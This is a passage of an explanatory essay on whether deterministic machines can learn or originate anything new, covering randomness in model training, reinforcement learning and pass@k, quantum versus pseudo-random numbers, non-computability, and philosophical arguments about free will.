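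In one experiment, researchers put a string of random characters in front of each training example. They then gave the trained model new random strings and always took its most probable next token. The outputs were varied and many were correct, even though the model made no random choices. Longer strings gave better scores. With a model of about two billion weights, ordinary sampling without the strings scored close to zero because the model kept producing the same few outputs.

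They don't fully understand why this works. One of their guesses is that a string fixes a single idea at the start, whereas ordinary sampling requires the model to consider many ideas at once as it picks each token. The tasks are tiny, the method needs special training, and it may not carry over to real writing or research. Training the larger model to predict several tokens at once, instead of one at a time, also helped, raising its score nearly fivefold on two of the tasks, so a shortage of randomness was only part of the problem.

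The experiment supports the view that creative work needs a source of variety. But the variety came from the input, and a pseudo-random generator can produce any number of meaningless strings.

Variety matters even more when a language model learns from its own attempts. In a common method called GRPO, the model tries each problem several times and a program marks the answers. Each attempt then gets credit according to how it compares with the others:

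credit = (mark − average mark) / standard deviation of the marks

Training makes attempts with positive credit more probable and the others less probable. If two of eight attempts are right, and the marks are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average mark is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. A right answer then gets a credit of about 1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58. If the model always chose its most probable token, all eight attempts would be the same, so every mark would equal the average. No attempt would get credit, and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

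So this method does fail without variety. It doesn't fail without real chance, as the two identical runs of Qwen3-8B show.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

AlphaZero found strong moves that it had rarely or never considered at the start of training. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning also helps language models find new solutions, or only makes them better at using abilities they already had.

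The usual way to investigate this is a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of about 92%. Many attempts therefore show what a model can do occasionally, as well as what it does reliably.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, across several model families and training methods. They concluded that the original models could already produce all the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. Training made successful lines of reasoning more frequent, but the trained models could no longer solve some problems that their original versions could occasionally solve.

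Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while lowering its chance of success over many attempts. Suppose a model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Its average success rate on one attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from about 96% to 50%.

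Others disputed that this is a general limit. In May 2025, Nvidia researchers reported in ProRL that after much longer training on more varied problems, a model could solve some problems that the original model failed at no matter how many attempts it got.

Part of the dispute is about what it means for a model to already have an ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof, and every ability would count as already present. The definition therefore has to limit the number of attempts, to 256 for example, and the choice of limit can decide whether an ability counts as new. Suppose a solution takes twenty steps and the original model gets each one right half the time. It will complete all twenty about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly fail. If training raises the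 success rate on each step to 99%, the model will complete the solution in 82% of attempts. By pass@256 this is a new ability, although training has only made the model more reliable at twenty steps it could already do.

Luck is an unreliable way to get there, however, because the model can learn from a success only after it has had one, and if the chance is one in a million, it may never have one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses repeated attempts to find the problems at the edge of a model's ability. A teacher then gives guidance on problems near or beyond that edge, supplying what the model's own varied attempts had failed to find, and reinforcement learning makes the new ways of reasoning more reliable. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose above their original levels for models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families.

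## Physical randomness and originality

Seeded generators supplied the variety in most of these learning experiments and could have supplied it in the rest. Turing did not expect more from physical randomness, though someone who accepts step 4 of the argument from determinism still might. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* he mentioned using radium or a roulette wheel to make a computer appear to have free will, but added that they were "not really even necessary", since a deterministic machine can look just as random from outside. He also thought that adding a random element, whether physical or deterministic, would not solve the main problem of how to program a machine to think.

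### Quantum numbers in machine learning

Researchers can now test Turing's remark with numbers from quantum devices. Bird, Ekárt and Faria (2019), in *On the Effects of Pseudo and Quantum Random Number Generators*, used a quantum processor to put a quantum bit into an equal mixture of 0 and 1, and then measured it. Like the decay of a radium atom, each result is a matter of chance, here with even odds. Thirty-two measurements made one number. For each task they trained 25 neural networks with starting weights from this source and 25 with starting weights from a pseudo-random generator:

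| Task | Average, pseudo-random | Average, quantum | Best network, pseudo-random | Best network, quantum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising accents | 98.73% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| Recognising mental states from brain waves | 63.84% | 66.45% | 65.35% | 68.17% |
| Sorting CIFAR-10 pictures | 73.3% | 73.3% | 74.43% | 75.35% |

Only the brain-wave result looks like a real difference. Scores within each group typically varied by less than a point, so the 2.6-point gap between the averages is very unlikely to be luck. But the networks were still improving when training stopped, so the quantum group may only have learned faster. Bird and colleagues also didn't report whether their quantum numbers were evenly spread. When they used the two sources to build decision trees instead of networks, the pseudo-random trees did very slightly better.

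Real quantum computers make errors, so their random numbers could well be unevenly spread. In *On the effects of biased quantum random numbers*, Heese, Wolter and colleagues (2021) compared four sources to separate the effects of bias and quantum origin. The first was an IBM quantum computer whose bits favoured 0 and failed 144 of 162 standard checks for randomness. The second was a laser device whose bits passed every check. The third was an ordinary pseudo-random generator, and the fourth was the same generator with the quantum computer's overall bias deliberately added. They trained 31 networks with numbers from each source to read handwritten digits, and more networks on two artificial memory tasks.

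They found no statistically significant difference between any of the sources. The difference closest to significance was on the digits, where the laser device did slightly better late in training, but the gap was small enough to be chance. They did not repeat Bird and colleagues' own experiments, so the brain-wave result remains unexplained. If there is an effect, they expect it to come from the bias, which a pseudo-random generator can imitate.

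The quality of the random numbers can greatly affect the results. *The influence of the random numbers quality on the results* (Antunes, 2025) compared seven pseudo-random generators, with 30 runs for each. One was a notoriously bad generator that multiplies by 65,539 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 2^31. It lowered the accuracy of one program for reading handwritten digits from about 97.5% to 94.4%. On a task that involved balancing a pole on a moving cart, the program scored 9 points out of a possible 500 with this generator, about 72 with two better generators of the same simple type, and between 285 and 328 with the other four.

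A learner can fail because its random numbers are poor. Antunes did not test a physical source of randomness, but found no significant difference between the best generators on any task. Antunes also mentions a study of a training method that switches off random parts of a network. In that study, true randomness helped on some data sets and hurt on others.

Theory gives a reason to expect such mixed results. In *Indistinguishability between quantum randomness and pseudo-randomness under efficiently calculable randomness measures*, Tsurumaru, Ichikawa and colleagues (2023) proved that no fast test can tell the output of a good cryptographic generator from quantum bits if an ordinary computer could efficiently simulate the quantum source. A source of fair coin flips meets this condition. The theorem assumes that such generators exist, as does Finzi and colleagues' result about them, but nobody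 has proved that they do.

This applies to learning because a learning program can serve as a test. If a program scored 90% with quantum numbers and 80% with numbers from a cryptographic generator, someone with an unlabelled supply of numbers could train the program on them and identify the source from the score. The theorem rules this out for any program that runs in a reasonable time. It doesn't cover weaker generators, such as the ones that gave poor results in the pole-balancing task.

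Mongia, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening the No-Go Theorem for QRNGs*, tried to tell the sources apart with a neural network that saw a hundred numbers between 0 and 255 and predicted the next. It predicted some simple generators correctly about 90% of the time, compared with 0.39% for guessing. But quantum devices normally pass their raw bits through a mixing formula to remove bias. After both kinds of bits had gone through the same formula, neither the network nor standard statistical tests could tell them apart.

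### Whether quantum bits are non-computable

Every pseudo-random sequence is computable, because a program prints it. There are theoretical reasons to think that quantum sequences are not computable. *How Real is Incomputability in Physics?* (Agüero Trejo, Calude and colleagues, 2023) describes a device that repeatedly measures a three-level quantum system. If certain assumptions about measurement hold, no program could print the sequence this device would produce by running forever. One assumption is that if a program could predict a measurement's results, the measurement must reveal a value that was already there.

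No statistical test can confirm this from a finite record, since a program can contain any finite list of bits. Agüero Trejo and colleagues add that a computable sequence can look perfectly balanced. For example, a simple rule, writing out every string of bits in order (0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on), produces a sequence in which every pattern eventually appears as often as it would in a random sequence.

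Researchers have therefore looked for indirect signs, using a test for whether a number is prime. To test 9, we pick a smaller number, such as 2, raise it to the power (9 − 1)/2 = 4, and divide by 9. If 9 were prime, the remainder would have to be 1 or 8. It is 7, so 9 isn't prime. If we pick 8 instead, the remainder is 1, which doesn't tell us whether 9 is prime. The full method also checks which of the two permitted remainders should occur. For any number that isn't prime, at least half of the possible picks show that it isn't.

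In 1978 Gregory Chaitin and Jacob Schwartz proved that a randomized primality test always gives the right answer if it takes its random choices from a long enough string of high Kolmogorov complexity. A pseudo-random string has low complexity, so a test that uses one might make mistakes that it wouldn't make with a quantum string. Calude, Dinneen and colleagues (2010), in *Experimental Evidence of Quantum Randomness Incomputability*, reported evidence of non-computability from tests inspired by this theory.

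A later study, *Experimentally Probing the Algorithmic Randomness and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness* (Abbott, Calude and colleagues, 2018), was less encouraging. It used 80 strings of 67 million bits from each of six sources: a quantum device, four pseudo-random generators and the digits of π. Two of the four prime-number tests found no difference between the quantum bits and the rest. In another, the quantum bits did better, but after Abbott and colleagues swapped all the 0s and 1s, the quantum bits did worse by about the same amount. Swapping doesn't affect whether a sequence is computable, so the difference came from the device's bias. The researchers couldn't explain the difference in the last test, which disappeared after the swap.

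Kavulich, Van Deren and Schlosshauer (2021), in *Searching for evidence of algorithmic randomness and incomputability*, repeated the tests with two other quantum sources and strings 25 times as long. They found no difference that pointed to non-computability. Their study also shows how little the tests can detect. One source was slow, so they made its strings by repeating 64,000 bits more than 26,000 times. Two of the four tests did not detect this repetition, even though it made the strings far from random.

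Agüero Trejo and colleagues later reported a positive result with an improved device. They used ten strings of 4.3 billion bits from each source and counted how often a block of bits wrongly passed a number as prime:

| Number tested | Python's pseudo-random generator | A cryptographic generator | Quantum device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 260 | 266 | 536 |
| 15 | 58 | 60 | 132 |

They took this statistically significant difference as an advantage for the quantum device, arguing that only a source with a great variety of bits would produce so many of these rare blocks. But Chaitin and Schwartz proved that a sufficiently complex string makes *no* such errors, so it is hard to accept twice as many errors as a sign of better randomness. Kavulich and colleagues measured the error rate across four pseudo-random generators and one quantum source. At the average rate they found, a string this long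 would make about 258 errors for the number 9. The two pseudo-random generators compared with the new quantum device made about that many, so the quantum device is the exception.

A flaw in the device could explain this. For the number 9, the blocks that cause errors consist almost entirely of the triples 000 and 111, so a source that favours one digit or tends to repeat itself will produce more of these blocks. The device misread its least stable state about 22% of the time. Agüero Trejo and colleagues don't report swapping the 0s and 1s, the check that exposed the earlier device's bias.

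### Machines with a non-computable part

Even a non-computable sequence of quantum bits would only record the outcomes of measurements. A machine would gain far more from a physical quantity that encoded something worth knowing. One example is a number between 0 and 1 whose k-th binary digit is 1 if the k-th computer program eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. Turing proved that no program can compute all of these digits.

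In 1995 the computer scientist Hava Siegelmann showed that a neural network with such a number as one of its weights can read the number's digits by repeated doubling. If the weight is 0.625, which is 0.101 in binary, doubling gives 1.25, so the first digit is 1. The network removes the 1 and doubles the remaining 0.25 to get 0.5, so the second digit is 0. Another doubling gives 1, so the third digit is 1. Siegelmann's networks can compute only what a Turing machine can if their weights are ordinary fractions, but a suitable non-computable weight lets them compute things that no Turing machine can.

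The philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot suggested in 1999 that a capacitor might store such a number as an exact amount of electric charge. They based this on Turing's work from the 1930s on machines that could consult an "oracle" for answers that no program could compute. Copeland argues more broadly, and correctly, that Turing never proved that nature contains only computable processes, and nobody has proved it since.

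The mathematician Martin Davis objected in 2004 that these machines give non-computable results only because somebody has assumed a non-computable input. His objection resembles Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in. But if the weight came from nature, no human would have specified it, and the network would contain information that no human had given it. Copeland and Siegelmann could accept Davis's description and still think such a machine worth looking for.

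Reading the number is a harder problem. De Leeuw and colleagues' machine read a coin's non-computable bias by counting heads. After N tosses, the proportion of heads will usually be within 1/√N of the true probability. The k-th binary digit is worth 1/2^k, so to read it we need

1/√N ≈ 1/2^k, which gives N ≈ 4^k

Finding the tenth digit takes about a million tosses. Finding the fiftieth takes about 10^30, which at a billion tosses a second would take some 40 trillion years, or nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. The coin's bias would also have to stay constant throughout, to within about one part in 10^15. With all fifty digits, the machine would know whether each of fifty programs stops.

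A capacitor has a different limit, because charge comes in whole electrons. One coulomb, a large charge for a capacitor, is about 6 × 10^18 electrons, so 63 binary digits can record the exact count. A deterministic computer could store the same 63 digits in a file. Without an independent way to find out which programs stop, nobody could confirm that the digits were correct.

Even if somebody overcame all these obstacles, Step 4 wouldn't follow, because Siegelmann's network is deterministic and would give the same answers every time. A result that no program can produce is non-computable, but it is non-deterministic only if the past doesn't determine it.

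### Penrose on mathematical understanding

The physicist Roger Penrose drew the same distinction when he argued that human understanding is non-computable. Suppose that a set of rules, F, captured everything mathematicians could ever prove, and that they knew F was reliable. Kurt Gödel showed how to construct a statement about numbers that amounts to "F cannot prove this". If F is reliable, the statement is true and F can't prove it. But mathematicians who know F is reliable can see that the statement is true, so F doesn't capture everything they can prove. Penrose concluded that no computer program could have their understanding.

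The argument's weak point is its assumption that mathematicians would know F to be reliable. A program might describe exactly how mathematicians think but be too complicated for any of them to recognise or check. Mathematicians also make mistakes, as Turing pointed out in 1950 when answering an earlier version of the argument. And a computer can follow Penrose's reasoning up to the assumption that F is reliable, since it can prove that the statement is true *if* F is consistent.

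Penrose did not think that randomness would help. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he described a toy universe that is deterministic but not computable. Each step depends on whether copies of certain shapes can cover an infinite flat surface without gaps. The future is settled because there is always a definite answer, but no program can work out the answer for every set of shapes. Penrose proposed that an undiscovered non-computable process of this kind occurs in the brain when quantum states collapse. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff located it in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. In 2000, the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that quantum states there would break down in about a ten-trillionth of a second, far too soon to affect a nerve signal. Hameroff and others dispute the figure.

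*Artificial General Intelligence, Noncomputability, and Dynamical Systems* draws on Penrose's argument to suggest that machines with human-level intelligence may need non-computable physics. There is no direct evidence for this. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude shows that ordinary computing can contribute a great deal to the kind of work Penrose had in mind, though it doesn't refute his logic. If Penrose is right, intelligent machines will need new physics, which a source of physical randomness such as radium won't provide.

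### The ultimate source of an action

Someone who concedes that a deterministic machine can learn things nobody knew can still argue that it originates nothing, because everything it does began with causes outside it. The word "originate" is Lovelace's, and the argument is close to an old dispute about free will.

The philosopher Robert Kane made the most developed case for it in *The Significance of Free Will* (1996). He argued that people are ultimately responsible for an act only if they are also responsible, at least in part, for whatever made it inevitable. If a man's character made him steal, he is ultimately responsible for the theft only if he helped form that character. If something earlier made him form it that way, he must be partly responsible for that too, and in a deterministic world the chain leads back to before his birth. Kane concluded that at least some of a person's choices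 must be undetermined.

Kane's example is a businesswoman who sees an assault in an alley on her way to an important meeting. She wants to help, but she also wants to get to the meeting. Kane suggests that this conflict causes activity in her brain that magnifies tiny quantum events, so the outcome isn't determined in advance. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) quotes a 1932 letter in which Turing, then nineteen, proposed something similar: that the will determines what atoms do in part of the brain, and the rest of the body amplifies this.

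The usual objection is that chance doesn't make a person the source of an act. If the decay of a radium atom in the woman's brain determines whether she stops, she is no more the source of the act than if her upbringing had determined it. Kane replied that she was trying both to stop and to go on, so whichever she does, she was trying to do it, for her own reasons. Similarly, a man who tries to break a glass table with his arm and succeeds has broken it himself, even if there was some chance that the table would survive the blow.

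That is a fair answer, but it relies on the reasons she already has, and the quantum event only settles which of them she acts on. A computer that used radium to settle a conflict between two of its goals would have the same structure, so anyone who denies that the computer originates its choice must point to something else it lacks, such as consciousness. The computer also wouldn't learn anything from the radium, just as the businesswoman learns nothing about the assault or the meeting from the noise in her brain.

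Derk Pereboom agrees with Kane that moral responsibility requires being the source of one's acts, but he doesn't think chance can provide this. In *Living Without Free Will* (2001) he describes four versions of a murder by a Professor Plum. In the first, neuroscientists control Plum's brain directly from moment to moment. In the second, they program him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, strict training in childhood has the same effect, and in the last, Plum is an ordinary person in a deterministic world. In every version Plum thinks the murder over and wants to commit it. Most people would excuse him in the first version, and Pereboom argues that no difference between one version and the next is important enough to change the verdict.

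The second version describes well how people make AI systems, which strengthens the fallback position. If Plum's programmers are the true source of the murder, a computer's programmers seem to be the true source of its discoveries. But Pereboom's argument ends by applying the same standard to an ordinary person. If a deterministic brain produced the theory of natural selection, then by this standard Charles Darwin did not originate it. Its source would lie in his ancestry, his education, the voyage of the *Beagle* and everything that led to them. Pereboom accepts such conclusions about blame and praise. He also argues that undetermined events in the brain wouldn't make anyone responsible, because nothing about the person would settle which event occurred.

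Unlike Darwin, a computer has makers with purposes. Alfred Mele's *Free Will and Luck* (2006) includes a thought experiment that tests how much this matters. A goddess called Diana, who knows all the laws of a deterministic world, assembles a fertilised egg so that the man who grows from it, Ernie, will do a particular thing thirty years later. Diana foresees and intends what Ernie does, so she may seem to deserve the credit or blame for it. AlphaZero's makers were more like ambitious parents than like Diana, because they intended it to win but did not foresee its moves.

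### Ability, alternatives and copies

Other philosophers deny that an author has to be an ultimate source. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), Daniel Dennett imagines two chess programs that play each other thousands of times on one computer. A pseudo-random generator varies their games, so restarting the tournament with the same seed reproduces every game exactly. If one program wins far more often, the explanation will be something about how it plays, perhaps that it looks further ahead or judges positions better.

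If we replace the pseudo-random generator with a truly random one, the individual games will be different, but the better program will still win more often, and for the same reasons. To judge whether it could have avoided a particular mistake, we can try similar positions and see whether it usually finds the right move. Replaying the same game with every bit identical doesn't help. Dennett thinks we judge people in the same way. When a golfer misses a short putt and says "I could have made that", other putts of that length are good evidence, and nobody needs to know whether the golfer's brain is deterministic.

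Kane and Pereboom would answer that Dennett has explained skill but not ultimate origin. That is true, but the original argument was about skill. Whether a computer can learn more than its makers specified is a question about what it can learn to do, and that is the same in both of Dennett's tournaments.

In *Why Free Will Is Real* (2019), Christian List argues that an agent can have alternatives even in a deterministic world. He sets three conditions for free will: an agent must have goals and intentions, have more than one possible course of action, and control which one it takes. The second seems to conflict with determinism, but a description such as "she is deciding between tea and coffee" fits a vast number of different arrangements of atoms. Some lead to tea and others to coffee, so both are possible as far as the description goes, even if each arrangement leads to only one.

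The same reasoning applies to a chess program that rates two moves equally and uses a seed to choose between them. Both moves are possible if we describe only the position and the ratings, but only one is possible if we also include the seed. Critics think List gets these alternatives by leaving out detail. If they are right, their objection applies equally to the tea drinker and the program.

List has since applied his conditions to AI systems and doesn't rule out that they could have free will. Frank Martela went further in 2025. One of his cases was Voyager, an agent that used a language model to explore the video game *Minecraft*, where it set its own tasks and wrote code for new skills. Martela concluded that Voyager has "functional" free will, because its behavior is best explained by treating it as having goals, choosing among options and acting on its choices. He didn't claim that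 it is conscious or that it escapes physical causes. This is a modest standard for free will, but List and Dennett require no more of people.

Aaronson considers whether brains, unlike computers, might be impossible to copy. He sets "free will" aside as largely outside science and asks instead about "freedom." A system is free in his sense if no outside observer can predict what it will do, even by giving reliable odds. A radioactive atom doesn't qualify, since physicists know the odds that it will decay in the next hour. An ordinary computer with a random number generator doesn't qualify either, because someone can copy its entire memory, run the copy, and work out how likely each output is.

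A brain might be different. Under the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, no process can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Aaronson suggests that some quantum states may have survived undisturbed since the early universe, and that brains may amplify them. If so, nobody could learn enough about a brain to predict it without disturbing those states. He says he remains sceptical of this picture and offers it mainly because future experiments could refute it.

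Engineers could presumably feed such noise to a computer too. Aaronson considers an objection about an AI that gets its unpredictable numbers from a gerbil in a box. It would be absurd to say the gerbil gave the AI free will, because engineers could replace the gerbil with a pseudo-random generator and the AI would be just as intelligent. He answers that nobody knows whether a brain's noise could be separated so neatly from its thinking. If it can, and if scientists can predict brains as well as they can predict a computer with a random number generator, then by Aaronson's standard people are no freer than the computer.
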